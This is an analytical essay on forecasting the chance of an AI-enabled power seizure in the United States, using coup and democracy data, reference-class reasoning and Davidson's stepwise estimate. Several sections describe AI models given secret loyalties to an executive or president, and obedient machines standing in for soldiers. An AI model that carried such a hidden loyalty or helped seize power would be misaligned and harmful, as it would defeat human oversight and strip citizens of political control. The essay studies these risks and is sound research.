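People also expected earlier inventions, such as radio, to transform political control, but rulers and plotters still needed soldiers. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar doubt, saying that industrialisation had already concentrated wealth, misinformation wasn't new, and AI systems that seemed quite capable hadn't caused much disruption.

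Hadshar agreed that she was predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past. She predicts this because AI could eventually do most or all human work, while each earlier machine took over particular tasks. Money is hard to turn into labour today. A billionaire has to find willing people with the right skills, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and the adult population can't be increased quickly. The owner of a capable AI system can add workers by paying for more computing power.

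How soon AI could do all human work is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects the difficulty of forecasting. The survey also predates the advances of 2026.

Technology has changed who holds power before. 80,000 Hours credits the printing press with helping to move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines with moving it from landowners to capitalists. In both cases, power went to a whole class of people rather than one ruler. A sceptic who wants to use the history of technology as a base rate must therefore decide whether AI is more like the radio or the factory, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about this question.

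The objection works better against fears of propaganda. Qureshi cited a study co-written by Hugo Mercier that found most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than others had suggested. Hadshar conceded that everything might turn out fine, since AI also makes facts easier to check. But she expects people to rely increasingly on AI to decide what deserves their attention, which would give the companies that train it a new kind of influence. Her prediction is plausible, but these habits are still forming.

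### AI for defenders, courts and rivals

If a usurper can use AI, everyone else can too. Davidson accepts that this matters. He gives two reasons for expecting AI to help a leader escape the checks on their power, and one is that the leader might deny opponents access to equally good systems. A leader whose opponents have equal access would not have this advantage.

Equal access would still leave his other reason, the replacement of people. Suppose a usurper has strength a, the defenders have strength d, and the usurper wins with probability

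a / (a + d)

If one person in a hundred would help the usurper and the other 99 would resist, the usurper's chance is 1%. If AI makes everyone ten times as effective, the chance is 10 / (10 + 990), which is still 1%. But if each side instead receives AI workers equivalent to 100 people, the chance rises to 101 / (101 + 199), or about 34%. The usurper gains from an equal split of AI workers because human numbers count for less. To keep the chance at 1%, the defenders would need 99 times as much AI as the usurper.

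The example simplifies real conflicts, but it shows that "defenders get AI too" is an incomplete argument without an account of how much AI they get and what that AI controls. Legislators with excellent AI advisers may still face a president whose AI runs the army. A court could use AI to write a ruling in minutes but would still need people to enforce it.

Hadshar says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal even if several equally advanced companies were competing to supply it. In this scenario, democracy is already backsliding and the companies fail to agree to refuse.

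Defenders would benefit most from AI that helps them find out what others are doing. 80,000 Hours recommends giving trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, access to the best capabilities when general release would be unsafe. This could expose an AI system's secret loyalty before anyone used it. It would do less against a president who controlled AI systems openly and legally.

### Resistance from people who already hold power

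Qureshi's main remaining doubt was that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power. Voters, rich people, rival AI companies and most politicians would lose from it. 80,000 Hours itself expects people with power to "fight tooth and nail" to keep it.

Hadshar replied that existing checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed and with human abilities. Nobody knows whether they would hold against vast numbers of AI workers. Change might come too quickly for institutions to respond, and the people with the most to lose might not recognise the danger. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most computing power, or what private deals companies and officials have made. Members of the elite would have to distinguish ordinary corruption from an arrangement that could exclude them permanently.

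They would also have other things to think about. Hadshar mentions the threat of war, unemployment, and arguments over whether AI systems deserve rights. Some could also be bought off. If AI makes everyone who owns capital extremely rich, a wealthy person might accept the money and give little thought to whether their children will have any political power.

These replies explain how resistance could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. Hadshar points out that people often neglect their own interests, and that elites remain divided over AI safety even though a catastrophe would hurt them too. But elites have also united against usurpers, sometimes within hours. Her stronger evidence is that companies are already racing to be first to develop artificial general intelligence and the United States openly seeks dominance in AI, even though such races can leave everyone worse off.

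The objection is most convincing when the usurper is an outsider, such as a company executive. Generals, officials and rival companies would all have reason to stop an outsider, and states have long experience of protecting their armies from infiltration. The objection is much less convincing when the usurper is already in charge. A president, for example, commands many of the people who could stop a seizure. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a corporate seizure harder while making one by government officials easier.

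### Laws, norms and coordination

A coup requires coordination. A sceptic can argue that a million copies of an AI model would have to divide up the work, avoid detection and run the country afterwards, as human plotters do, whereas people who fear AI coups sometimes treat the copies as a single army with a single will. Intelligence also doesn't exempt anyone from the law, and most clever and ambitious people pursue their goals legally because the alternatives are risky.

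Copies of a model can probably coordinate more easily than officers can. The copies share the same training, and a developer can change all of them at once, whereas a general has to win over each colonel separately. In a seizure led by a human, the systems also only need to obey, rather than decide to rebel.

Davidson raises a more serious difficulty on AXRP. Hundreds of specialised AI systems might run different pieces of equipment and interact in complicated ways, since a general-purpose model wouldn't control every robot and drone directly. A company's secretly loyal model would have to help design these systems so that its loyalty carried over into the finished weapons. Human contractors or less capable AI systems might review the designs, and the military would be looking for Chinese sabotage. Davidson thinks this may prove too hard, and that it is difficult to tell in advance. He describes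 robots replacing soldiers one for one as a simplification.

This is a good reason to doubt the corporate scenario but a weaker reason to doubt that a president could take control. A president could order the military to build its systems to obey him and wouldn't need to hide anything from the military's inspectors.

Laws constrain a usurper only if someone enforces them. AI systems trained to put the law above any leader could enforce it more reliably than soldiers who wait to see which side is winning. Systems trained to put the leader first would not enforce it against that leader. Whether ordinary legal constraints will carry over to AI depends on choices that governments and companies have yet to make, so neither sceptics nor those alarmed about the risk can assume the answer.

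### The pace of institutional change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

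Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials still take years. Armies face similar delays because they have to buy equipment, test it and decide who may command it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, soldiers and officials will keep their jobs for some time after AI could technically replace them, and the historical record will stay useful for longer than you would expect from the capabilities of the newest models.

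They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking is easy to check because a break-in either works or doesn't, while outmanoeuvring a legislature is very open-ended. An aspiring usurper might therefore get excellent hacking from AI long before getting good political strategy, though some tasks, such as guarding a gate, require neither.

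Slow institutions can be a weakness as well as a protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that faster technological progress has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't accelerate with it. If people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during the past century, they would have made worse decisions about its technological change. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

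These two positions are easier to compare if we separate the time it takes to automate the critical jobs, A, from the time it takes courts, legislatures and inspectors to adapt, R. The country is exposed for

R − A

years if that number is positive, and not at all if it is negative. Suppose automating the army takes 12 years and adapting the checks takes eight. Slow change has then protected the country. If competition with a foreign power cuts the 12 years to six, the country is exposed for two years. Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to expect both A and R to be long, but the danger depends on which is longer.

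Qureshi put the case for a long A to Hadshar on the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointing out that military procurement is notoriously slow. Hadshar said this made her more worried, because she fears that armies will move slowly for years and then very quickly, without ever having learned to vet AI properly. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. Such a rush is not guaranteed, and a bureaucracy that delays AI may use some of the time to examine it, but the delay lasts only as long as the people in charge accept it.

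Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, partly so that people can benefit from AI sooner, and don't treat slowness as a goal. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make exclusive access less likely. Their position therefore supports a lower estimate of the near-term risk, but only if governments use the time to prepare.

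### Disagreements about AI and about politics

Some of these disputes are about what AI will be able to do, such as whether machines can take over critical jobs without human help, whether one developer can gain a lasting lead, and whether a hidden loyalty can survive in a complicated military system. Tests and experience should gradually settle these disputes.

Other disputes are political, and better AI won't resolve them. People can agree on every forecast about capabilities and still disagree about whether soldiers' refusal was what protected rich democracies, whether elites would unite in time, or whether a legislature would let a president decide who commands the army's machines. Hadshar's disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is largely political, since both sides expect rapid progress in AI but differ over how well institutions would cope. Disputes about the speed of adoption are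 partly about capabilities and partly political, because adoption depends on how reliable the systems are and on who wants to use them.

Hadshar has said that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its current level, and that she would expect institutions to respond in time if the world kept changing at its usual speed. Davidson is unsure whether secret loyalties would work technically, whether an executive would go that far, and whether governments would have introduced effective checks by then.

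## How the choice of reference class changes the estimate

Powell and Thyne's data give the average country a better than even chance of a successful coup within 30 years. Treisman's Polity and V-Dem models give the United States a 1% or 2% chance of losing its democracy over the same period. Both estimates are based on careful counts of real events. They differ so much because the reference class is all countries in the first and rich, old democracies in the second, and the United States belongs to both.

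### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). For a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to move there, the two statistics are both correct but support opposite choices. He needs data about consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, who may be few, and more data about Englishmen or consumptives in general would not help him.

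The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this as the "problem of the reference class" in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He thought that probabilities are frequencies, and many philosophers concluded that the problem was a defect of that view.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival views of probability also face the reference class problem. Many forecasters treat a probability as a degree of belief. They still have to choose a class if they require their beliefs to fit the evidence, because they must decide which frequencies to fit them to. If they require only that their beliefs be consistent, it is unclear why anyone should act on them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point in a dispute about judging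 single cases.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, there is one probability that someone seizes power in the United States given that it is a rich democracy, and another given that it is a democracy in decline. The two don't contradict each other, because there is no single unconditional probability for both to estimate. Hájek concedes that a person who has to act still needs to know which one to act on.

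### Six answers to one question

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that someone will carry out an AI-enabled power seizure in the United States within 30 years. The table shows the estimate each reference class would give. The figure for all countries comes from *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which uses the Cline Center's coup data. The other figures come from records described in earlier sections or from short calculations explained below.

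| Reference class | Record | Implied risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups, all countries, 1950–2021 | 173 in 5,076 country-years | 65% over 30 years | Most coups happened in poor, young autocracies |
| Breakdowns, adjusted for American wealth and age | Treisman's Polity and V-Dem models | 1.2–2.1% over 30 years | Few breakdowns in similar countries |
| Self-coups, all countries, 1950–2010 | 52 in about 9,150 country-years | 16% over 30 years | Coup lists miss slow takeovers |
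| Democracies already backsliding | 23–71% survived | 29–77% per episode | Scholars disagree about which cases belong |
| Earlier transformative technologies | No seizure in a rich, old democracy after 4 to 24 inventions | 2–10% per invention | The length of the list decides the answer |
| Distribution of power among states and companies | No state or company holds most of the total | Close to zero | Taking over one country doesn't require most of the world's power |

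The figures in the last three rows aren't for a 30-year period, so comparing them with the others takes some judgement. None of the rows contains a case in which AI replaced the people a usurper needed.

### Why the 65% is absurd for the United States

Baker and colleagues began with about 130 countries and counted each country in each year as one observation, so a year with several coups counts once. They lost more than half their observations because figures such as income were missing, which left 4,678 years without a coup, 225 with a failed coup and 173 with a successful one. The success rate is 173/5,076, or 3.4% a year. At that rate, a country's chance of at least one successful coup in 30 years is 1 − 0.966^30, or about 65%. The missing data hardly affect the annual rate, since the full panel has 376 years with a successful coup out of 10,764, or 3.5%.

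If the chance of a successful coup were 3.4% a year, the United States would have had less than one chance in 3,000 of having none from 1789 to 2026. The countries where coups succeeded were very different from the United States. In the year of a successful coup, the average Polity score was −4, the regime had lasted less than six years on average, and a typical income was about $3,000 per person.

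The economists' own model allows for such differences. A global game is a mathematical model in which many people separately decide whether to join an attack, each with slightly different information about how strong the target is. It captures much the same problem as Singh's account of soldiers trying to guess which side will win. In this version an attempt takes place if the benefit of success is positive, and it succeeds if enough people join to overcome the regime's strength. In the simpler of the economists' two main models, the yearly probability of an attempt is

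Φ(27.29 − 0.0136 × year − 1.427 × growth − 0.175 × ln(income) − 0.00646 × age − 0.0119 × Polity score)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and age is the number of years since the regime last changed. Rough American values for 2019 are 2% growth, an income of $60,000, an age of 210 years and a Polity score of 10. The sum in the brackets is then about −3.6, and the probability of an attempt is about 0.02% a year, or half a percent over 30 years. For the average country in the sample, the chance of at least one attempt in 30 years is 91%. Both numbers come from the same dataset.

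The estimate of half a percent is fragile, though. The average regime in the full panel was 16 years old, so the formula extrapolates the effect of age far beyond most of the cases it is based on. If age stops lowering the risk after 50 years, the American figure rises to about 0.5% a year, or 14% over 30 years. With a statistical model, a forecaster doesn't have to choose a single reference class, but she still has to decide how far to trust the model for a country unlike nearly all the others.

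Baker and colleagues found that wealth, age and democracy mostly affect whether anyone attempts a coup, with little sign that they affect whether an attempt succeeds. But the model assumes that a regime's strength has no influence on whether people try, so if plotters held back because they expected to lose, this would appear in the model as a lack of benefit. The result therefore can't show whether people in rich democracies have little to gain from a coup or expect to fail, and a forecaster can't use it to decide whether AI that improved a usurper's odds would lead to more attempts.

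### Takeovers and backsliding

Someone who agrees with Davidson that presidents are more dangerous than generals would use incumbent takeovers as the reference class. No list of these is as complete as the coup lists. Dividing the 52 self-coups that Powell and Thyne set aside by the same 9,150 country-years gives about 0.6% a year, or 16% over 30 years.

The 16% estimate could be too high or too low for the United States. It may be too high because many self-coups took place in countries with weak courts and little experience of democracy. But the 52 cases come from lists of coups, whose compilers were looking for sudden events, so a gradual takeover like Venezuela's could easily be missing.

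The forecaster could also restrict the class to democracies that have started to backslide, which raises the risk sharply. Brownlee and Miao find that 29% of them broke down, while Boese and colleagues find that 77% did. Whether the United States belongs in this class is disputed. Its V-Dem scores for 2025 put it there, but someone who thinks V-Dem's experts have become harsher judges could leave it out. The forecaster's opinion of the expert ratings can therefore move her estimate from about 2% to at least 29% before she considers AI.

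### Earlier technologies

The class of earlier technologies appeals to people who think AI is one more invention that alarmed its contemporaries. No one used radio, television, computers or the internet to seize a rich, old democracy. After n inventions without a seizure, the Jeffreys prior puts the chance that the next one leads to a seizure at

0.5 / (n + 1)

which is 10% for these four. With nine inventions on the list it is 5%, and with 24 it is 2%. A forecaster can easily reach 24 by adding the telegraph, the railway, aircraft and so on. She could also shorten the list by counting television as a kind of radio. Nothing about the world changes when she does this, but her estimate does.

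The estimate depends just as much on how the event is defined. If the event is "a technology changes who holds power", the record includes the printing press and factory machines, and the estimate goes up.

### How power is distributed

Wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and power among nations all tend to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few members have large shares and the rest have much smaller ones. One member rarely holds 80% of the total. People who doubt that AI will take over the world have used this pattern to argue that no single AI system, or unified group of systems, is likely to dominate all its competitors. A sceptic could extend the argument to a human with a large AI workforce.

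Suppose that the kth largest holder has a share proportional to 1/k^s. The largest then holds

1 / (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …)

of the total. If s is 1, which is a common pattern, the largest of 200 countries has 17%. To reach 80%, s would have to be about 2.8, which makes the largest holder seven times as big as the next. The world looks nothing like that. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, and Walmart's revenue equals 0.6% of it.

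This argument has some force against the idea that one person could rule the world, although it assumes that AI will not change the shape of the distribution, and a company that automated its own research might change it. The argument has much less force against the seizure of one country. The sixty soldiers who took power in Dahomey had started with a tiny share of their own country's power, let alone the world's.

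Concentrated power also no longer looks unusual if the forecaster's reference class is "political systems" rather than "large organisations". Power is spread among nations but concentrated within many of them. Even in 2016, when V-Dem counted a record 95 democracies, nearly half the world's countries were autocracies, most of them under one leader or a small group. That doesn't mean the United States has a 50% chance of becoming an autocracy, because the figure describes how many countries are autocracies, not how often democracies turn into them.

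### The spread in a similar exercise

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to do this systematically for a different question in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He wanted a prior for the chance that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction by 2070, and for the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. That risk comes from AI systems themselves, so his numbers don't directly measure the risk that a president or chief executive will use AI to seize power, but they do show how much estimates from reasonable reference classes can differ.

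He used six reference classes, including the arrival of a more intelligent species, known threats to human survival such as asteroids, and defects in ordinary products such as cars and medicines. Depending on how he chose and combined them, his estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of extinction, and from 5% to 60% for the share of resources that AI would control.

Some of the spread came from within a single class. The figures he collected on how often a newly intelligent species drives others extinct ranged from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7%, while their weighted geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, was 0.5%. For inventions that seemed threatening at the time, his estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0.6% to 6.3%. The Jeffreys prior gives about 0.6% for a list of 80 inventions without a catastrophe and about 6.3%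 for a list of seven, so this tenfold gap could come entirely from how finely someone divides up the history of technology.

Freitas-Groff expected the complaint that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He thinks the complaint is informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his analysis, the more weight someone puts on what humans have done to other animals, the more worried they should be.

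That defence also works for the table above. A forecaster can get below about 2% only by relying on the survival of rich democracies or on the distribution of power, or by compiling a long list of inventions. She can get above 20% only by using coups in poor countries or by treating the United States as a democracy in decline. This narrows the argument, because almost nobody defends the estimate based on coups, while plenty of people defend the one based on democratic decline.

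### Davidson's two steps

Davidson didn't use a reference class for his estimate. On the AXRP podcast, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability to AI systems taking over by themselves. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked why the coup estimate wasn't higher or lower, Davidson answered by working through the scenario.

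He considers some parts fairly likely. He thinks a very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI, and that either the government will gain a lot of control over it or power will stay with executives who face few effective checks. He also expects those executives to use AI to increase their influence at least a little. His example was Elon Musk, who he said was already changing the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

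Two further steps seemed less likely to him, and he suggested 40% for each. First, someone would have to do something egregious, such as creating a secret loyalty, before the world introduced checks that made it difficult. Then the plan would have to work technically, with the loyalty spreading into military equipment and the AI not secretly pursuing its own goals.

Multiplying them gives 16%, which Davidson treated as being in the rough range of 10%. If the parts he considers fairly likely amount to two more steps with an 80% chance each, the product is

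0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 10%

but he did not put numbers on those. Small changes to the two uncertain steps matter a great deal. At 30% each their product is 9%, and at 50% each it is 25%. While explaining his answer, Davidson also noticed that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

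This method has one clear advantage over every class in the table: it is about AI. Someone who disagrees can identify the step they dispute, and evidence about hidden loyalties in AI systems would bear directly on one of the steps. Its weakness is that the 40% estimates are not based on observed frequencies. History might help estimate an executive's willingness to commit an egregious act, since that is a question about people, but Davidson would then have to choose a class of executives, or of people offered great power, and the estimate would again depend on that choice.

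A precise scenario can also mislead. Dividing an event into steps makes it easy to leave out a route, as Davidson nearly did, or an obstacle. His 10% estimate lies well inside the range that the reference classes produce, but this is weak confirmation because the range runs from near zero to 77% and would contain almost any guess.

### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's rule works well when one class lies inside another. Rich, old democracies are a subset of all countries and have a different record, so hardly anyone would dispute that a forecaster who knows the United States is one should ignore the 65%.

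Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, write that the problem arises for a single case when an individual belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. The United States is a rich, old, presidential democracy, and by V-Dem's scores it is also backsliding. A forecaster who follows the rule of using the narrowest class should look at rich, old, presidential democracies that are backsliding, and the United States may well be the only one.

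Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so his narrowest class contains nobody else, and the chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33% depending on which of the wider classes one picks. (In fact the numbers give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Forecasters are seldom so lucky.)

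Narrowing a class also leaves less data. If the forecaster keeps only the closest matches, say 300 of 1,500 independent country-years without a breakdown, the upper bound on the 30-year risk rises from 6% to 26%. This rise comes from the smaller sample, even though no democracy has become less safe. Reichenbach's rule requires "reliable" statistics, but it doesn't specify how many cases that takes, and it provides no way to decide whether having a president is a more important similarity than being rich.

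Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions made in large numbers. Suppose two models predict which hospital patients will need to return, and both match the frequencies in every class anyone has checked but disagree about many individuals. A researcher can treat the patients on whom they disagree as a new class. The outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong, and the researcher can then correct it. Treisman's models make predictions for many democracies every year, so in principle others can test them this way.

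Forecasts of an AI-enabled seizure of power in the United States can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a seizure in the next 30 years at 2%, another puts it at 10%, and none occurs. The first gave that result a probability of 98% and the second gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.09, which gives hardly anyone reason to change their mind about who was right.

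### Weighted averages

A forecaster who can't choose a class might average the estimates from several, such as 65% from coups in all countries, 2% from coups in rich, old democracies, 16% from self-coups and 5% from a list of nine inventions. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 22% and the geometric mean is 10%. The geometric mean matches Davidson's figure by coincidence. If she leaves out the 65%, which she doesn't believe, the means fall to 8% and 5%.

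The combined estimate depends on the weights, on the type of average, and on whether an implausible class gets any weight at all. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to the classes he found less informative, and describes the weighting as intuitive. Averaging is still useful for showing that an estimate doesn't depend on one favoured comparison. But an extreme value pulls the arithmetic mean a long way, and the geometric mean falls to zero if any class has a frequency of zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

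Averaging also makes sense only for estimates of the same thing. Coups and self-coups are different events, and a country can suffer either. For the average country, the chance of at least one in 30 years is closer to 1 − 0.35 × 0.84, or 71%, than to the average of 65% and 16%. Treisman's figure for the United States already covers both kinds of breakdown, so averaging it with a figure for self-coups mixes a total with one of its parts. The forecaster has to work out how the classes relate before combining their estimates.

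### Dropping the phrase "outside view"

Forecasters often call an estimate based on similar past cases the "outside view", and one based on the details of the case the "inside view". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people use both methods with equal skill. Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments, found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

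The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the phrase "outside view" now gives some methods credibility they haven't earned. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he lists what he had heard people call the outside view. Besides reference classes, the list includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports using reference classes, and he objects to people citing it in support of the other methods.

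Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, but he doesn't want them to give up reference classes, or even the suspicion of weird ideas. He also criticizes a common recipe in which a forecaster makes some outside-view estimates, adds an inside view if she feels like an expert, and blends them with weights chosen by intuition. He says this is not what Tetlock recommends.

Kokotajlo's advice would improve the debate about AI coups. "On the outside view, an AI coup in America is very unlikely" could mean that Treisman's models give a low hazard, which others can check, or that the speaker finds robot armies hard to take seriously. Kokotajlo also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which may rest on a few loosely similar cases. By that standard, the records of coups and democratic breakdowns are reference classes for ordinary political risk, while the comparisons with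 radio and with the sizes of companies are analogies. Davidson's 10% comes from a simple model whose inputs are guesses, as he admits.

Better labels don't settle how similar a past case must be to the new one to count. One rough test is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. The coups in Dahomey in 1967 and Seoul in 2024 had little in common, but the outcome of both depended on what human soldiers chose to do. A takeover that a president planned with AI but sent human soldiers to carry out would fit in with them fairly well, while one carried out by machines that obeyed every order would not. Partly automated armies fall between these two, and a forecaster would have to decide which of them are similar enough to include.

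## How much of the historical evidence can be rescued

Forecasters can still use parts of the historical record even if they can't decide whether a partly automated army is comparable to past armies. They can break a seizure of power into stages and use history for the stages that still depend on people. They can also estimate the risk separately for a future in which usurpers need other people and one in which they don't, then weight the two estimates by how likely each future is. Finally, they can look beyond lists of coups for rulers who needed unusually little cooperation.

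### Breaking a seizure into stages

For a seizure to happen and last, someone has to try, nobody must stop the plot before it begins, resistance has to fail, and the new ruler has to stay in control. The probability of all four is

P = P(someone tries) × P(nobody stops it early) × P(resistance fails) × P(control lasts)

where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

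The Cline Center's list provides figures for the two middle stages. Of its 1,161 recorded plots, 880 (76%) got as far as an attempt, and 472 of those (54%) succeeded, so 41% of all the plots put the plotters in power. That percentage sets a limit on what AI could do by improving plotters' chances. If every recorded plot had succeeded, there would have been about two and a half times as many successful coups. A tenfold increase would have to come mostly from more people trying, or from countries where plots fail far more often than average. (The limit is really somewhat higher, because nobody records the plots that plotters quietly drop.)

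The figures also depend on where one stage ends and the next begins. Baker and colleagues count conspiracies as weak coup attempts, and in their data all 198 country-years with a weak attempt ended in failure. But the Cline Center uses the label "conspiracy" for thwarted plots, so these probably failed by definition, and the result doesn't show that small plots never work. Sixty soldiers were enough in Dahomey. Leaving conspiracies out raises the success rate in these data from 45% to 59%.

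History is most useful for estimating whether someone will try to seize power, because the desire to stay in power doesn't depend on whether an army uses soldiers or machines. In Little and Meng's data, about a quarter of leaders who reached the end of a final term made a serious attempt to stay, though none of them governed a democracy. There is also a long record of opportunism, with coup attempts more common when the economy is weak. Baker and colleagues report that average income per person grew by 1.9% in years without a coup and by 0.2% in years with a failed one, and shrank by 2.1% in years with a successful one. In their simpler model, if a country with a typical 7.8% yearly risk of an attempt goes from 2% growth to a 10% contraction, its risk the following year rises to about 10.6%. A forecaster can reasonably expect recessions to keep tempting people to seize power when armies have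 more machines.

The evidence on the later stages is harder to rescue, because those stages depend on informers, soldiers and officials whom AI might replace. The economists found that coup attempts have become less common over the decades, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. We can't assume that share will hold, because every coup in that period depended on soldiers, and the success rate is the figure that obedient machines would change most directly.

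Crises also make it risky to estimate the stages separately. Forethought warns that a war, a pandemic or political instability could lead a government to deploy AI under emergency powers with little scrutiny. The same crisis could then tempt a leader to try and weaken the resistance. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious crisis, and these are the probabilities with and without one:

| | Someone tries | The attempt succeeds | Both |
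|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis (80%) | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Crisis (20%) | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.2%. If the forecaster averages each column first, she gets a 5.6% chance of an attempt and an 18% chance of success, which multiply to only 1.0%. Her estimate is about half the overall risk because multiplying the averages assumes that attempts are no more likely when they are more likely to succeed.

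### Mixing two futures

Let w be the probability that AI removes a usurper's need for other people's cooperation during the period. Let h be the risk of a seizure over the period if that doesn't happen, and q the risk if it does. Then

P = (1 − w)h + wq

History can help estimate h, but w is a forecast about technology and how armies and governments will adopt it. The table uses an h of 0.5% over the whole period.

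| Chance that AI removes the need for cooperation (w) | P if q is 1% | P if q is 5% | P if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55% | 0.95% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.95% | 4.6% | 27% |

With w at 50%, raising q from 1% to 30% multiplies the estimated risk by about twenty, while quadrupling h from 0.5% to 2% adds only three quarters of a percentage point. So unless w or q is very small, the long dispute over how safe rich democracies have been matters less than what happens without the old protections.

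The formula also shows which values of w and q give Davidson's 10%. If h is 2%, his figure for the risk without AI, then q has to be 18% when w is 50%, 42% when w is 20%, and 82% when w is 10%. If w is below about 8%, the risk can't reach 10% even if q is 100%. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and a sceptic could be about w, which depends partly on how fast armies buy and trust new machines.

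The mathematics comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which considered fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. The paper points out that when a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that estimate assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

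Flaws of that kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates for the United States, even without any argument about AI. Treisman's Lexical Index model implies a 0.0006% risk over 30 years. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, this adds 0.001% and nearly triples the total. The same allowance barely changes his Polity estimate of 1.2%.

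Doubt about a very low estimate usually raises it because, as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any alternative is higher. For the United States, with w at 50% and h at 0.5%, AI that reliably defended the constitution could at best halve the historical figure, to 0.25%. With q at 30%, the formula gives about 15%, thirty times the historical figure.

A second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument for safety is flawed. A sceptic can offer several reasons why the United States is safe, including its wealth, the age of its democracy and its political habits. If two of these reasons each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. But if both protect democracy by making soldiers and officials unwilling to help a usurper, obedient machines could defeat both at once, and the chance of both failing would stay near 10%.

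Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if the argument fails is usually the hardest number to estimate. For an AI-enabled seizure, this risk is q, and coup lists and democracy ratings contain no cases from which to calculate it. Any historical evidence about q has to come from rulers who could do without some of the people other rulers needed.

### Rulers who needed few taxpayers

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from a source such as oil rather than taxes on its citizens. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, explain why this might matter. A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with people who can hide their money or move it abroad. To persuade them to pay, he has to promise not to abuse his power, and institutions such as a parliament make the promise credible. Oil revenue lets him avoid this bargain and gives him money to buy off opponents and pay for repression.

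AI could have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its selfish reason to keep taxpayers healthy and content.

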